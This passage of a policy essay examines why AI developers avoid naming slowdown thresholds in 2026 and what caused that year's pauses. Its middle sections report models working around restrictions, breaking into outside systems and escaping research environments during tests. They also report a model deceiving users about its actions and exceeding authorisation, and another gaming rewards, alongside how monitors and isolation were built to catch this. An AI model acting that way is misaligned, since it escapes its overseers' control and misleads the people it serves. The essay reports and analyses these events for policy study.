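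An offer to stop if everyone else does may, however, create a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction of output. An agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict output is illegal in itself, and a safety motive is unlikely to make it legal. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, judges weigh its benefits against its harm to competition. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' society justify a ban on competitive bidding on grounds of public safety.

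Holland & Knight contrast a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with joint spending on safety research by companies that each set their own timetable. A court would view the joint spending far more favorably. Antitrust law therefore discourages the kind of agreement a regulator would find most useful, in which all the companies accept the same trigger for slowing down.

Wired reported in September that OpenAI had asked lawmakers in Washington whether AI companies could legally agree to slow down together, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*. Abdullahi (2026) gave a similar account in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*. In his essay of 12 September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would welcome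 federal safety requirements. He added that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

Altman's remark is consistent with OpenAI's question. He was talking about beginning to give people confidence that frontier AI is safe, and a company can do much of that by itself, for instance by letting evaluators in, but a common limit on pace needs an agreement. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, published on 7 October, that AI companies have also approached both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

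On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They claim that the companies struck an illegal deal, largely on the day Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed it. They also cite the July staff letter as evidence that the coordination began earlier. The claim may be weak, but if plaintiffs can present an essay and a few posts as a conspiracy, a company's lawyers may well advise it not to publish an offer with a specific threshold.

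Antitrust officials have been calmer. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited any developer with a concern to discuss it, and alluded to the government's 2014 guidance on sharing information about cyber threats. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety, so no exemption is needed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes both, and points out that the 2014 guidance doesn't necessarily cover agreements about the pace of development or the timing of releases. The officials' reassurance is therefore weakest on the question OpenAI asked.

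Even so, antitrust law explains only the lack of a *joint* threshold. The plaintiffs don't object to a company that decides alone to slow its own progress, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. They also don't object to companies that ask Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). A developer could therefore put a number in a proposal to Congress with little antitrust risk. Altman said in July that he supported legislation to slow AI development, according to Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026), but OpenAI has still not named a limit.

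### Courts, investors and the charge of self-interest

A company that sets a threshold for itself avoids the antitrust problem but faces others. Holland & Knight list fiduciary duties, liability and private lawsuits among the further risks of pacing arrangements. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a company published a threshold and later ignored it, the threshold would be useful evidence in a deception case, whereas a promise to slow down "as needed" is very hard to violate.

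Investors would care about a threshold too, since it could stop a company from training its next product. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that by September Anthropic had confidentially submitted draft papers for a stock market listing. This explanation is plausible, and it is supported by Karnofsky's account of how damaging a crossed threshold could have been. But direct evidence is likely to stay scarce, because companies have little reason to announce that they are being vague because their lawyers advised it.

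Many critics go further and say the slowdown itself serves the companies. They suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that benefit it at the public's expense. The conservative opinion site Townhall argues in *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race* (2026) that a slowdown would freeze competition and prop up a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and points to Anthropic's upcoming stock market listing. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that "a small group of commercially aligned companies" should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver.

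The charge also has a financial version. Training new models is very expensive, so a company that trains fewer of them while still selling the old ones has better profit margins, which helps if it is about to sell shares. It needs its rivals to slow down too, or they will take its customers.

Amodei (2026) replies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic has long argued for well-considered regulation, even when this drew accusations of regulatory capture, and has tried to put "prudence over profit". What the companies have given up is better evidence than his word, but it is mixed. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, whereas Anthropic kept preparing to go public as it called for a slowdown.

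The charge of capture also does little to explain why developers are vague. A company that wanted to hold back its rivals would ask for a precise rule that suited its own products, because a call to slow down "when needed" restrains nobody. A cap on how capable models may be, like the one OpenAI proposes, would hold back the leaders first and let others catch up. But a cap on everyone's *rate* of progress, which Amodei wants the leading companies to agree on, would tend to preserve the leaders' advantage. Gomez and Ferguson therefore have more reason to worry about rate limits and antitrust waivers than about vague statements.

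Vagueness helps a company's image, because the company can look responsible without promising anything. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* includes "marketing ploy" before the listing as one reading of Amodei's essay. The actual pauses count against the theory that image is the only motive, because the companies gave something up by pausing. They don't refute it, because a company may give up little in a short pause and still gain a good reputation.

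### Not knowing and not wanting to say

The numbers developers have given so far, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, limit them in small and predictable ways. A capability threshold could halt a company's development for years. A company might prefer to promise a short fixed delay because it fears its rivals, its shareholders or the courts, or because it wants to stay free to decide later. It might also prefer one because it doesn't know how dangerous a model is, and a fixed delay doesn't require that knowledge. The pattern fits all of these explanations.

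It is particularly hard to tell whether developers avoid naming conditions because they don't know the right ones or because they want to keep their discretion, since a thoughtful person can move from one reason to the other. Karnofsky argues that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought, and that in a fast-changing field a wrong one can make it harder to do the right thing later. This is a reasonable argument for flexibility, but also a convenient one. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that Amodei, and Karnofsky through his marriage, stood to become billionaires when Anthropic listed its shares. The conflict of interest doesn't make Karnofsky wrong, but it is a good reason for someone without shares in the company to check his conclusion.

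A regulator could test the rival explanations by asking each developer, separately and in confidence, what measured level of capability should require everyone to stop. Developers could answer without coordinating with one another, revealing their answers to investors or offering to stop alone. Those that still gave no number would have to say that they don't know or that they would rather not be bound. If several independently gave similar numbers, not knowing where to set the threshold would no longer be a good reason to leave it out of a law.

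## What set off the slowdowns of 2026?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all held back work of some kind in 2026. Most often, a model had done something it was not allowed to do, and the company stopped the related work until it had repaired its defences. A danger threshold written years earlier clearly played a part only once, when OpenAI found that its model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability.

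The table lists the main pauses and delays roughly in the order they began. In the last column, "no" means the company did not cite a threshold or event that it had named beforehand as a reason to stop.

| Activity stopped | Cause | Length | What had to happen before it resumed | Trigger named beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: changes to its training environments (April) | Flawed environments arrived faster than staff could check them | About a month | Anthropic re-certified each repaired environment | No |
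| Meta: release of the Muse agent | Muse misbehaved in staff tests | Several months, to 8 September | No public condition | No |
| OpenAI: internal use of a long-running model | The model worked around its restrictions | Not published | New safeguards caught most of the earlier failures | No |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models (July) | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | No |
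| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models (July) | Claude models entered real computer systems during tests | Several weeks | Testers agreed to isolation and live monitoring | No |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Same incidents | Several weeks, longer for some | A new automated monitor, or a manual review | No |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability | Until 28 August | New security rules and more evidence of alignment | In part |
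| OpenAI: Astra work below a new security standard (7 August) | Astra might be "Critical" | Varied by task | Each task met the new standard | Yes |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of frontier models (20 September) | A research model gained internet access | 11 days | Repairs after a security test | No |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra (28 September) | Poor results for honesty and staying within scope | Cancelled | None announced | In part; OpenAI gave no value |
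| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model (November) | No incident; more time for security and alignment | At least six weeks | Anthropic is satisfied with its safeguards | No |

### When models overstepped their limits

OpenAI's staff had been making limited use of a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in mathematics. OpenAI withdrew access after the model repeatedly worked around restrictions to finish its tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, explains that OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour. The company built new tests from these failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably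 more of the unwanted actions. It judged the ones they missed to be minor, so it restored limited access.

This was a sensible way to decide when to restart, but OpenAI could design it only after learning what had gone wrong. The company conceded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", which is a problem for any regulator who hopes to list every trigger in advance.

On the day that post appeared, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. This was apparently the start of its response to the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a security test. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.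 It did not disclose this publicly until 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold then, while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about how the models behaved.

In the August post, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability. The dates suggest that only the incident started the two-week pause. If the pause began on 20 July, it was over by about 3 August, before OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that Astra might be Critical. In its later account, the company also attributes the pause to the incident alone. Concern about Astra may well have prolonged the hold on the largest run, which was meant for future versions of that model.

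OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests. It found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as it recounts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, then reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. In late July, Anthropic stopped outside organisations' cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks and software in which a model practises.

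Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, after Anthropic built an automated monitor for it, but some environments still had to wait for human review. The date the outside evaluations restarted is less clear. Gizmodo reported at the time that Anthropic had not said when it would lift that pause, but Anthropic now says in its post that they have resumed.

Stopping evaluations is an awkward kind of slowdown because a developer uses them to find out whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If training continues without them, the model becomes more capable while the developer learns less about it. Anthropic reduced this problem by also pausing the riskier training.

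Anthropic's pre-release tests had also given no warning. The company wrote in a later assessment of the incidents that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". A rule based on existing behavioural tests would therefore have missed the problem at both companies, where staff learned of it from what the models actually did.

### OpenAI's eleven days in September

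On 12 September, hours after Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, former Trump official David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). OpenAI stopped eight days later, but it attributed this to another incident, in which a research model gained limited access to the internet.

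The halt was broader than the one in July because it covered internal use of frontier models as well as reinforcement learning. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* describes the wider background, including news that OpenAI's agents had exceeded their tasks on US government websites. Public pressure may have made a broad halt easier to justify, though OpenAI's explanation is more direct evidence of what started it.

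During the pause, OpenAI tightened its security, then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded in several ways, and the company fixed the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had blocked internet access by then and did not reveal the restart until 23 October.

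For three weeks, the public did not know that the year's best-known pause had ended. OpenAI itself decided that the repairs were good enough. A day before it revealed the restart, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

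The September incident came 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under stricter security rules. The new rules may have been too weak. Alternatively, better monitoring may have caught a fairly small breach that would have gone unnoticed in the spring, in which case a second pause is a sign of improvement. Either way, meeting a restart condition in August did not mean the danger had passed.

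OpenAI had adopted its own trigger during the summer. If its monitoring system raises a highest-priority alert and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This trigger leaves less to judgement than any other that developers described in 2026, because staff who are still unsure at the deadline have to stop. But it applies only to the activity that raised the alert, so nobody could have predicted from the rule that OpenAI would stop training all its frontier models for 11 days.

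The monitoring also uses computing power, and continues to do so after training resumes. OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Some of that computing power could otherwise have gone to research, so the monitoring itself slows progress slightly.

### Delays without an incident

OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra while its training was still paused. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and tended to exceed what users had authorised, as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

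In this case, testing did lead to a slowdown before the public had the model. But Jain did not say what standard a model must meet, so outsiders can't predict which model will fail next. At the start of the same month, OpenAI had called the previous version its most aligned model to date, so a developer cannot assume that a newer version will behave at least as well. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI will keep the underlying model and train it further, so development of its successors could continue even though customers went without the product for a while.

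Meta's delay was even less like a slowdown of frontier development. Muse is an agent, a program that operates apps on a user's behalf, though news reports often call it a model. Meta had already unveiled Muse Spark, the model that came to power the agent, in April, and by then it had a version of the agent it could have released. But in staff tests, Muse had sometimes disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites, and the company spent months on its safety features.

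The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's decision to pull the trigger on Meta's AI agent* cites three people with knowledge of an August meeting, who said Mark Zuckerberg ended the delay by declaring Muse ready because he feared losing ground to Instinct, a start-up with 14 employees. Two of them said the executives he was addressing knew that Muse had recently changed a user's password without permission. Meta disputes that pressure from Instinct played a part. If the anonymous account is right, the delay ended because of a competitor too small to have been covered by an agreement among the frontier developers.

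Anthropic slowed some of its work in the first half of the year without any public incident. In February it undid three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview, because the model had begun finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Staff had been creating new environments faster than they could check them, and during the freeze they flagged defects in more than 10% of those in use. Around the same time, Anthropic announced that it would not release Mythos to the public because of its hacking ability, and it moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work.

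The engineers' move was unusual in that Anthropic set strict criteria each team had to meet before returning to its normal work. Most teams had met them by early summer. So a company can set a restart condition before a slowdown starts, at least when it chooses when to slow down and has time to plan.

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining, announced on 30 November, is the only case in the table in which a developer postponed the start of a new frontier model. Anthropic is continuing small-scale research during the delay, according to Mynavi News. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work in recent months and was moving more than a hundred others.

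Amodei was probably right, in the narrow sense, that no incident caused the delay. But the company had spent the summer dealing with incidents, and it would be surprising if they had no influence. The Business Times notes that Democratic victories in the midterms had made safety legislation more likely, and that Anthropic had been a public company for two weeks. Its shares rose more than 10% on the day, recovering from an earlier slide, so a short delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors. It isn't possible to tell from one delay how much each of these things mattered to the decision.

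### The threshold OpenAI had named in advance

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is the closest thing in the year's events to a trigger that worked as intended. Under the current version, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

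On 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, and extended monitoring to every use in which the model acted as an agent. The framework required the company to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

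OpenAI did not settle whether Astra was Critical until 1 September. The model had a perfect score on a public test of hacking ability, but OpenAI worried that it might have seen some of the test material in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws and asked experts to assess the model on well-protected software. The threshold is defined in words, so no single score decided the matter, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes from all this evidence together that Astra had crossed it.

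At the Critical level, OpenAI had to guard against criminals using Astra to attack important systems and against Astra taking harmful action that nobody had asked for, both during development and before release. OpenAI trained the model to refuse forbidden requests more firmly. In tests designed to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relied on further layers of protection for the rest. In another test, which gave the models extremely hard or impossible tasks, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

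OpenAI also reserved the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards might wrongly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The restricted rollout began on 3 September.

The threshold was useful because it made OpenAI act on a suspicion, 25 days before the company was sure and before any customer had the model. Anthropic had treated a doubtful case the same way in 2025. But OpenAI's formal declaration on 1 September didn't stop anything, because in the same post the company judged its safeguards sufficient for release. The framework required safeguards to come first, so the length of the slowdown depended on how quickly OpenAI could build them. Since OpenAI also judged whether they were adequate, an outsider cannot tell whether the company waited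 long enough.

The framework also missed the year's most consequential incident, the Hugging Face attack. The models involved had not crossed the Critical threshold, since Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical and it was not involved. A capability threshold gives little protection against a less capable model that does something it shouldn't. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the existing framework.

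### Could a regulator have written these triggers?

Eight of the eleven rows in the table stem at least partly from models that overstepped their limits in use or during tests. The pattern is weaker than that count makes it look. The Hugging Face incident led to two of OpenAI's pauses and, through the search it prompted, two of Anthropic's. OpenAI accounts for six rows, and Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI have none, either because they had no reason to stop or because they stopped without announcing it. A developer that noticed a similar incident and carried on would have had little reason to publish that, so nobody can work out from these cases how often an incident leads to a pause.

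Still, a regulator could have written a reasonable trigger at the beginning of 2026 without forecasting any of this, because the general kind of event was predictable even though the dates were not. A rule could have required a developer to stop the relevant work whenever its model entered an outside system without permission. The conditions for restarting would not have been very hard to write either, because OpenAI and Anthropic made much the same repairs each time, isolating the models better, restricting their internet access and monitoring them live.

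Such a rule would depend heavily on developers noticing incidents and admitting to them. Anthropic found its own only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. If every discovery led to an expensive halt, companies might look less carefully, the same temptation Karnofsky described with capability thresholds. The pauses of 2026 reveal little about how strong that temptation would be, because they were voluntary and lasted from days to months, and none tested whether a company would report an incident that could stop its training for a year.

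An incident is also late evidence, because the model has already done what the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI and Anthropic repaired their defences and carried on after the incidents of 2026. Relying on incidents as the main trigger for a slowdown makes sense only if the first really serious one is also likely to be recoverable.

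## Is it better to act early or to wait for evidence?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic mostly learned about dangers after a model had done something wrong. A regulator who wants to act sooner has to act on weaker evidence. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A city could easily have kept cars out in 1900 but had little reason to. By 1960 its residents knew about the smog and the deaths, but many of them could no longer get to work without driving.

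Yoshua Bengio and about a hundred other experts call the AI version of this the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If governments act on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, a dangerous capability may arrive so suddenly that they have no time to prepare. Collingridge was mainly worried about society coming to depend on a technology over decades, whereas these experts worry more about how quickly new capabilities can appear.

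Since nobody can foresee all of a technology's harms, Collingridge recommended choices whose mistakes people can notice quickly and correct easily. He didn't conclude that people should stop technologies early. His advice allows fast progress wherever mistakes are recoverable, so the case for an early slowdown depends heavily on how permanent the harm would be.

### What waiting is worth

In a 1974 paper on whether to develop wild land, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized the case for delaying a choice that can't be undone. A developer who waits can still build later, but nobody can restore a wilderness after building on it. If people will know more later about what the land is worth, leaving it alone now has an extra benefit, called option value, because it keeps both choices open. This benefit exists even for someone who is indifferent to risk, but only if the harm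 is hard to undo and people learn something by waiting.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these two conditions matter. Suppose AI development lasts for two periods. Going fast yields a benefit of 10 per period, and going slow yields 6. The technology is dangerous with probability *p*, in which case going fast causes a catastrophe that brings a one-time loss of 200 and ends all later gains. Going slow is always safe.

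Going fast from the start brings 20 if the technology is safe and 10 − 200 = −190 if it is dangerous, which averages 20 − 210*p*. Suppose people who go slow in the first period find out whether the technology is dangerous. They get 6, then speed up and get 10 if it is safe, or stay slow and get another 6 if it isn't. Their average is 16 − 4*p*. The table compares these averages with those in two other cases.

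| Case | Fast from the start | Slow first, then decide | Slow in both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent harm; a slow period reveals the danger | 20 − 210*p* | 16 − 4*p* | 12 |
| Recoverable harm; a slow period reveals the danger | 20 − 24*p* | 16 − 4*p* | 12 |
| Permanent harm; a slow period teaches nothing | 20 − 210*p* | 16 − 200*p* | 12 |

In the top row, slowing down is better when *p* is above about 2%. In the middle row, the harm is a loss of only 20 and people can reverse it by going slow in the second period, so slowing down is better only when *p* is above 20%.

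If a slow period yields no new information, a temporary slowdown is never the best option. It is better than going fast only if *p* is above 40%, but staying slow permanently is better than a temporary slowdown whenever *p* is above 2%. That leaves going fast or staying slow permanently, and staying slow is better when *p* is above about 4%.

At a *p* of 3%, the only reason to slow down is the chance to learn. Without that chance, staying slow brings 12, less than the average of 13.7 from going fast. Slowing down first averages almost 15.9 when learning is possible.

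Real tests reveal something, but not everything. If people have only a 50% chance of discovering a real danger during the slow period, a temporary slowdown is the best choice only when *p* is between about 3.7% and 3.9%. With a 90% chance, the range widens to roughly 2% to 17%. A temporary slowdown is therefore hard to justify unless people expect to learn a lot from it. Anthropic's biology trial is a discouraging example because its results were ambiguous.

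The example also suggests how precisely a regulator needs to know the risk. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer saw no difference between a 1%, a 10% and a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the harm is permanent and the tests are good, 10% and 20% lead to the same decision, but 1% leads to the opposite one. If the harm from the catastrophe were 2,000 instead of 200, slowing down would be the better choice at any probability above about 0.2%, so all three probabilities would lead to the same decision, as Dwyer's view implies.

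### Learning by waiting or by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this logic to a whole economy. Every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched by then will be unable to switch back. They also assume that the harm grows with the technology's capability, because a model that gets better at writing also gets better at writing disinformation.

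People in this economy learn by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes them more confident that none is coming. In the paper's main example, they start out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and that, if one is, it will take 20 years to arrive on average. Their estimate of that chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and about 3% after 40.

The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do least harm, and to speed up once people are fairly sure it is safe. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8% a year.

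A better technology can take longer to spread, partly because the potential harm also grows faster. In addition, when growth is nearly as high as the rate at which people discount the future (4% a year in the example), most of the benefit lies far ahead. A few years of delay then sacrifice relatively little of it, and avoiding a disaster matters more. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the benefit, though, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

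Companies on their own would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a tax on its use equal to the expected harm to everyone else, or a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors. The tax should eventually fall to zero only if people learn about the danger faster than the technology improves, which is a hard condition for frontier AI to meet.

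The 40 years are a poor guide to how long a pause in training should last, because Acemoglu and Lensman study the use of a technology, not its development. Their model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, which rules out the explosive progress that people fear from recursive self-improvement. And because the technology keeps changing, a safe year with one model is weak evidence about the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was more deceptive than its predecessor.

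Their case for delay also depends on people being able to discover harms without deploying AI, as *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, points out. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning". He contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using AI, and are more likely to discover them the more widely it is used.

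Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 per period, but does damage of 20 per period if AI is harmful. If the chance of harm is 60%, using it for one period loses 2 on average, but people then know whether it is harmful. If they can stop using it when it is, the second period has a 40% chance of bringing 10 and otherwise brings nothing, for an average gain of 4. This outweighs the average loss of 2, so they should adopt AI everywhere to find out, even though it is more likely to be harmful than not. The same holds until the chance of harm reaches two-thirds.

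If people cannot stop using AI once they have started, they should be more careful. At a 40% chance of harm, they would adopt it everywhere if there were nothing to learn. Because they can learn, they should hold back about a quarter of it for the second period. At 51%, they would not adopt it at all without the chance to learn, but with it they should try a little under half. (These figures come from Gans's payoff function, because a formula in his January 2024 draft contains a slip.)

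The next table shows how the chance to learn changes the best amount of adoption in the first period. Optimists are people who would adopt AI even if they could learn nothing more about it.

| | People can reverse adoption | People cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| **They learn by using AI** | More adoption | Less for optimists, more for mild pessimists |
| **They learn in the lab** | No change | Less for optimists, no change for pessimists |

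The incidents of 2026 fit learning by doing better than lab learning. OpenAI's staff discovered only by using a long-running model that it worked around its restrictions, and Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal the behaviour its models later showed. Both companies would probably have learned less about these faults if they had completely halted training and internal use.

But they learned from limited use, and that doesn't justify releasing models faster. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* similarly recommends more small-scale experiments to identify harms while people can still limit the damage. Such experiments are difficult to keep small. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began as a security test.

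### How much risk are growth and longer lives worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth, but he does not model how people might learn more over time. In his main example, AI raises living standards by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People decide how many years to use it before switching it off for good.

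If another year of AI raises people's income by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing them, the risk is worth taking as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is ten. Jones starts this ratio at about six. It rises as people get richer, since extra income matters less to them and survival matters more.

How quickly the ratio rises depends on how quickly extra income loses its appeal. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, the ratio is 6 + ln *c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. It reaches ten when people are about 55 times as rich, after 40 years of AI and a 33% cumulative chance of extinction. If satisfaction instead levels off towards a maximum, one standard formula gives a ratio of 7*c* − 1. The ratio then reaches ten, and people should stop, after about four and a half years, at a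 cumulative risk of about 4%. Both assumptions are common in economics, and no test of an AI model can show which is right.

Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also lengthens their lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this further by counting the people who die while waiting for superintelligence. He considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and they would then live about 1,400 more years on average. If launching superintelligence would kill everyone with probability *x*, their life expectancy would be 1,400(1 − *x*) years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below about 97%.

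Bostrom's 97% risk figure comes from comparing building superintelligence now with never building it, and he isn't recommending that risk. People could also build it later, when it is safer. About 2.5% of people would die during each year of waiting, so waiting is worthwhile as long as a year of safety work improves everyone's chances by more than that.

A simplified version of Bostrom's calculation starts with a 50% risk. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, people should wait about nine years, until it is just under 20%. If the risk halves each year, they should wait about four years, until it is around 3%. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting loses more lives than it saves and they should launch immediately. Bostrom's own models also give the longest waits when safety work makes moderately slow progress.

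He also expects safety work to go fastest soon after human-level AI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. In many of his scenarios, people should therefore hurry to that point, then pause briefly before deploying the system. This assumes they can contain it safely during the pause. Most of the models that broke out in 2026 were unreleased, so such a pause would need much better security than OpenAI had that summer.

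Bostrom's most useful result for regulators is that people do better with a launch policy that responds to safety tests than with any fixed launch date. Under such a policy, they launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. His model assumes that nobody knows at first how risky the system is, and that it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. The result holds even though the tests, while they expose the worst systems, are poor at telling a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system with a 20% risk still passes four times out of five.

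*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has drawn strong objections. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls its support for rushing "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A commenter on the LessWrong version thinks the calculation has "close to zero relevance for policy" because it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replies that he wouldn't endorse counting only people alive today as a complete view, but that it may be one part of a more plausible one. If future generations also counted, extinction would be a vastly greater loss than the deaths of everyone alive today, and even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made it less likely.

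These four papers reach different conclusions mainly because each changes a different part of the two-period example. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn while going slow, whereas Gans assumes that they learn by going fast. Jones changes the size of the loss of 200 relative to the gain of 10 from going fast. Bostrom lowers the gain of 6 from going slow, because people die while they wait. If going slow gained nothing, slowing down would still be better whenever the chance of the loss was above 5%. If going slow lost 20 a period, that threshold would be about 17%.

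For a *temporary* slowdown, Acemoglu and Lensman's disagreement with Gans about what people can learn matters most. The size of the loss and the benefits given up by waiting affect how much risk people should accept, but what people can learn determines whether a slowdown that later ends makes sense at all. This disagreement is also the easiest to settle with evidence, because developers can record which faults they found in tests and which they found only in use.

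### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policy should depend much less on such calculations. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They doubt that anyone can give meaningful probabilities for AI catastrophes, so they prefer policies that help whether or not the more alarming forecasts are right.

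Narayanan and Kapoor mainly recommend building resilience, meaning society's ability to limit damage and recover from it. Examples include fixing software flaws before attackers find them, screening orders for synthetic DNA and requiring companies to report incidents. They argue that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers would concentrate power, and that one leak could defeat the restriction. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they think drastic restrictions would make the world less safe.

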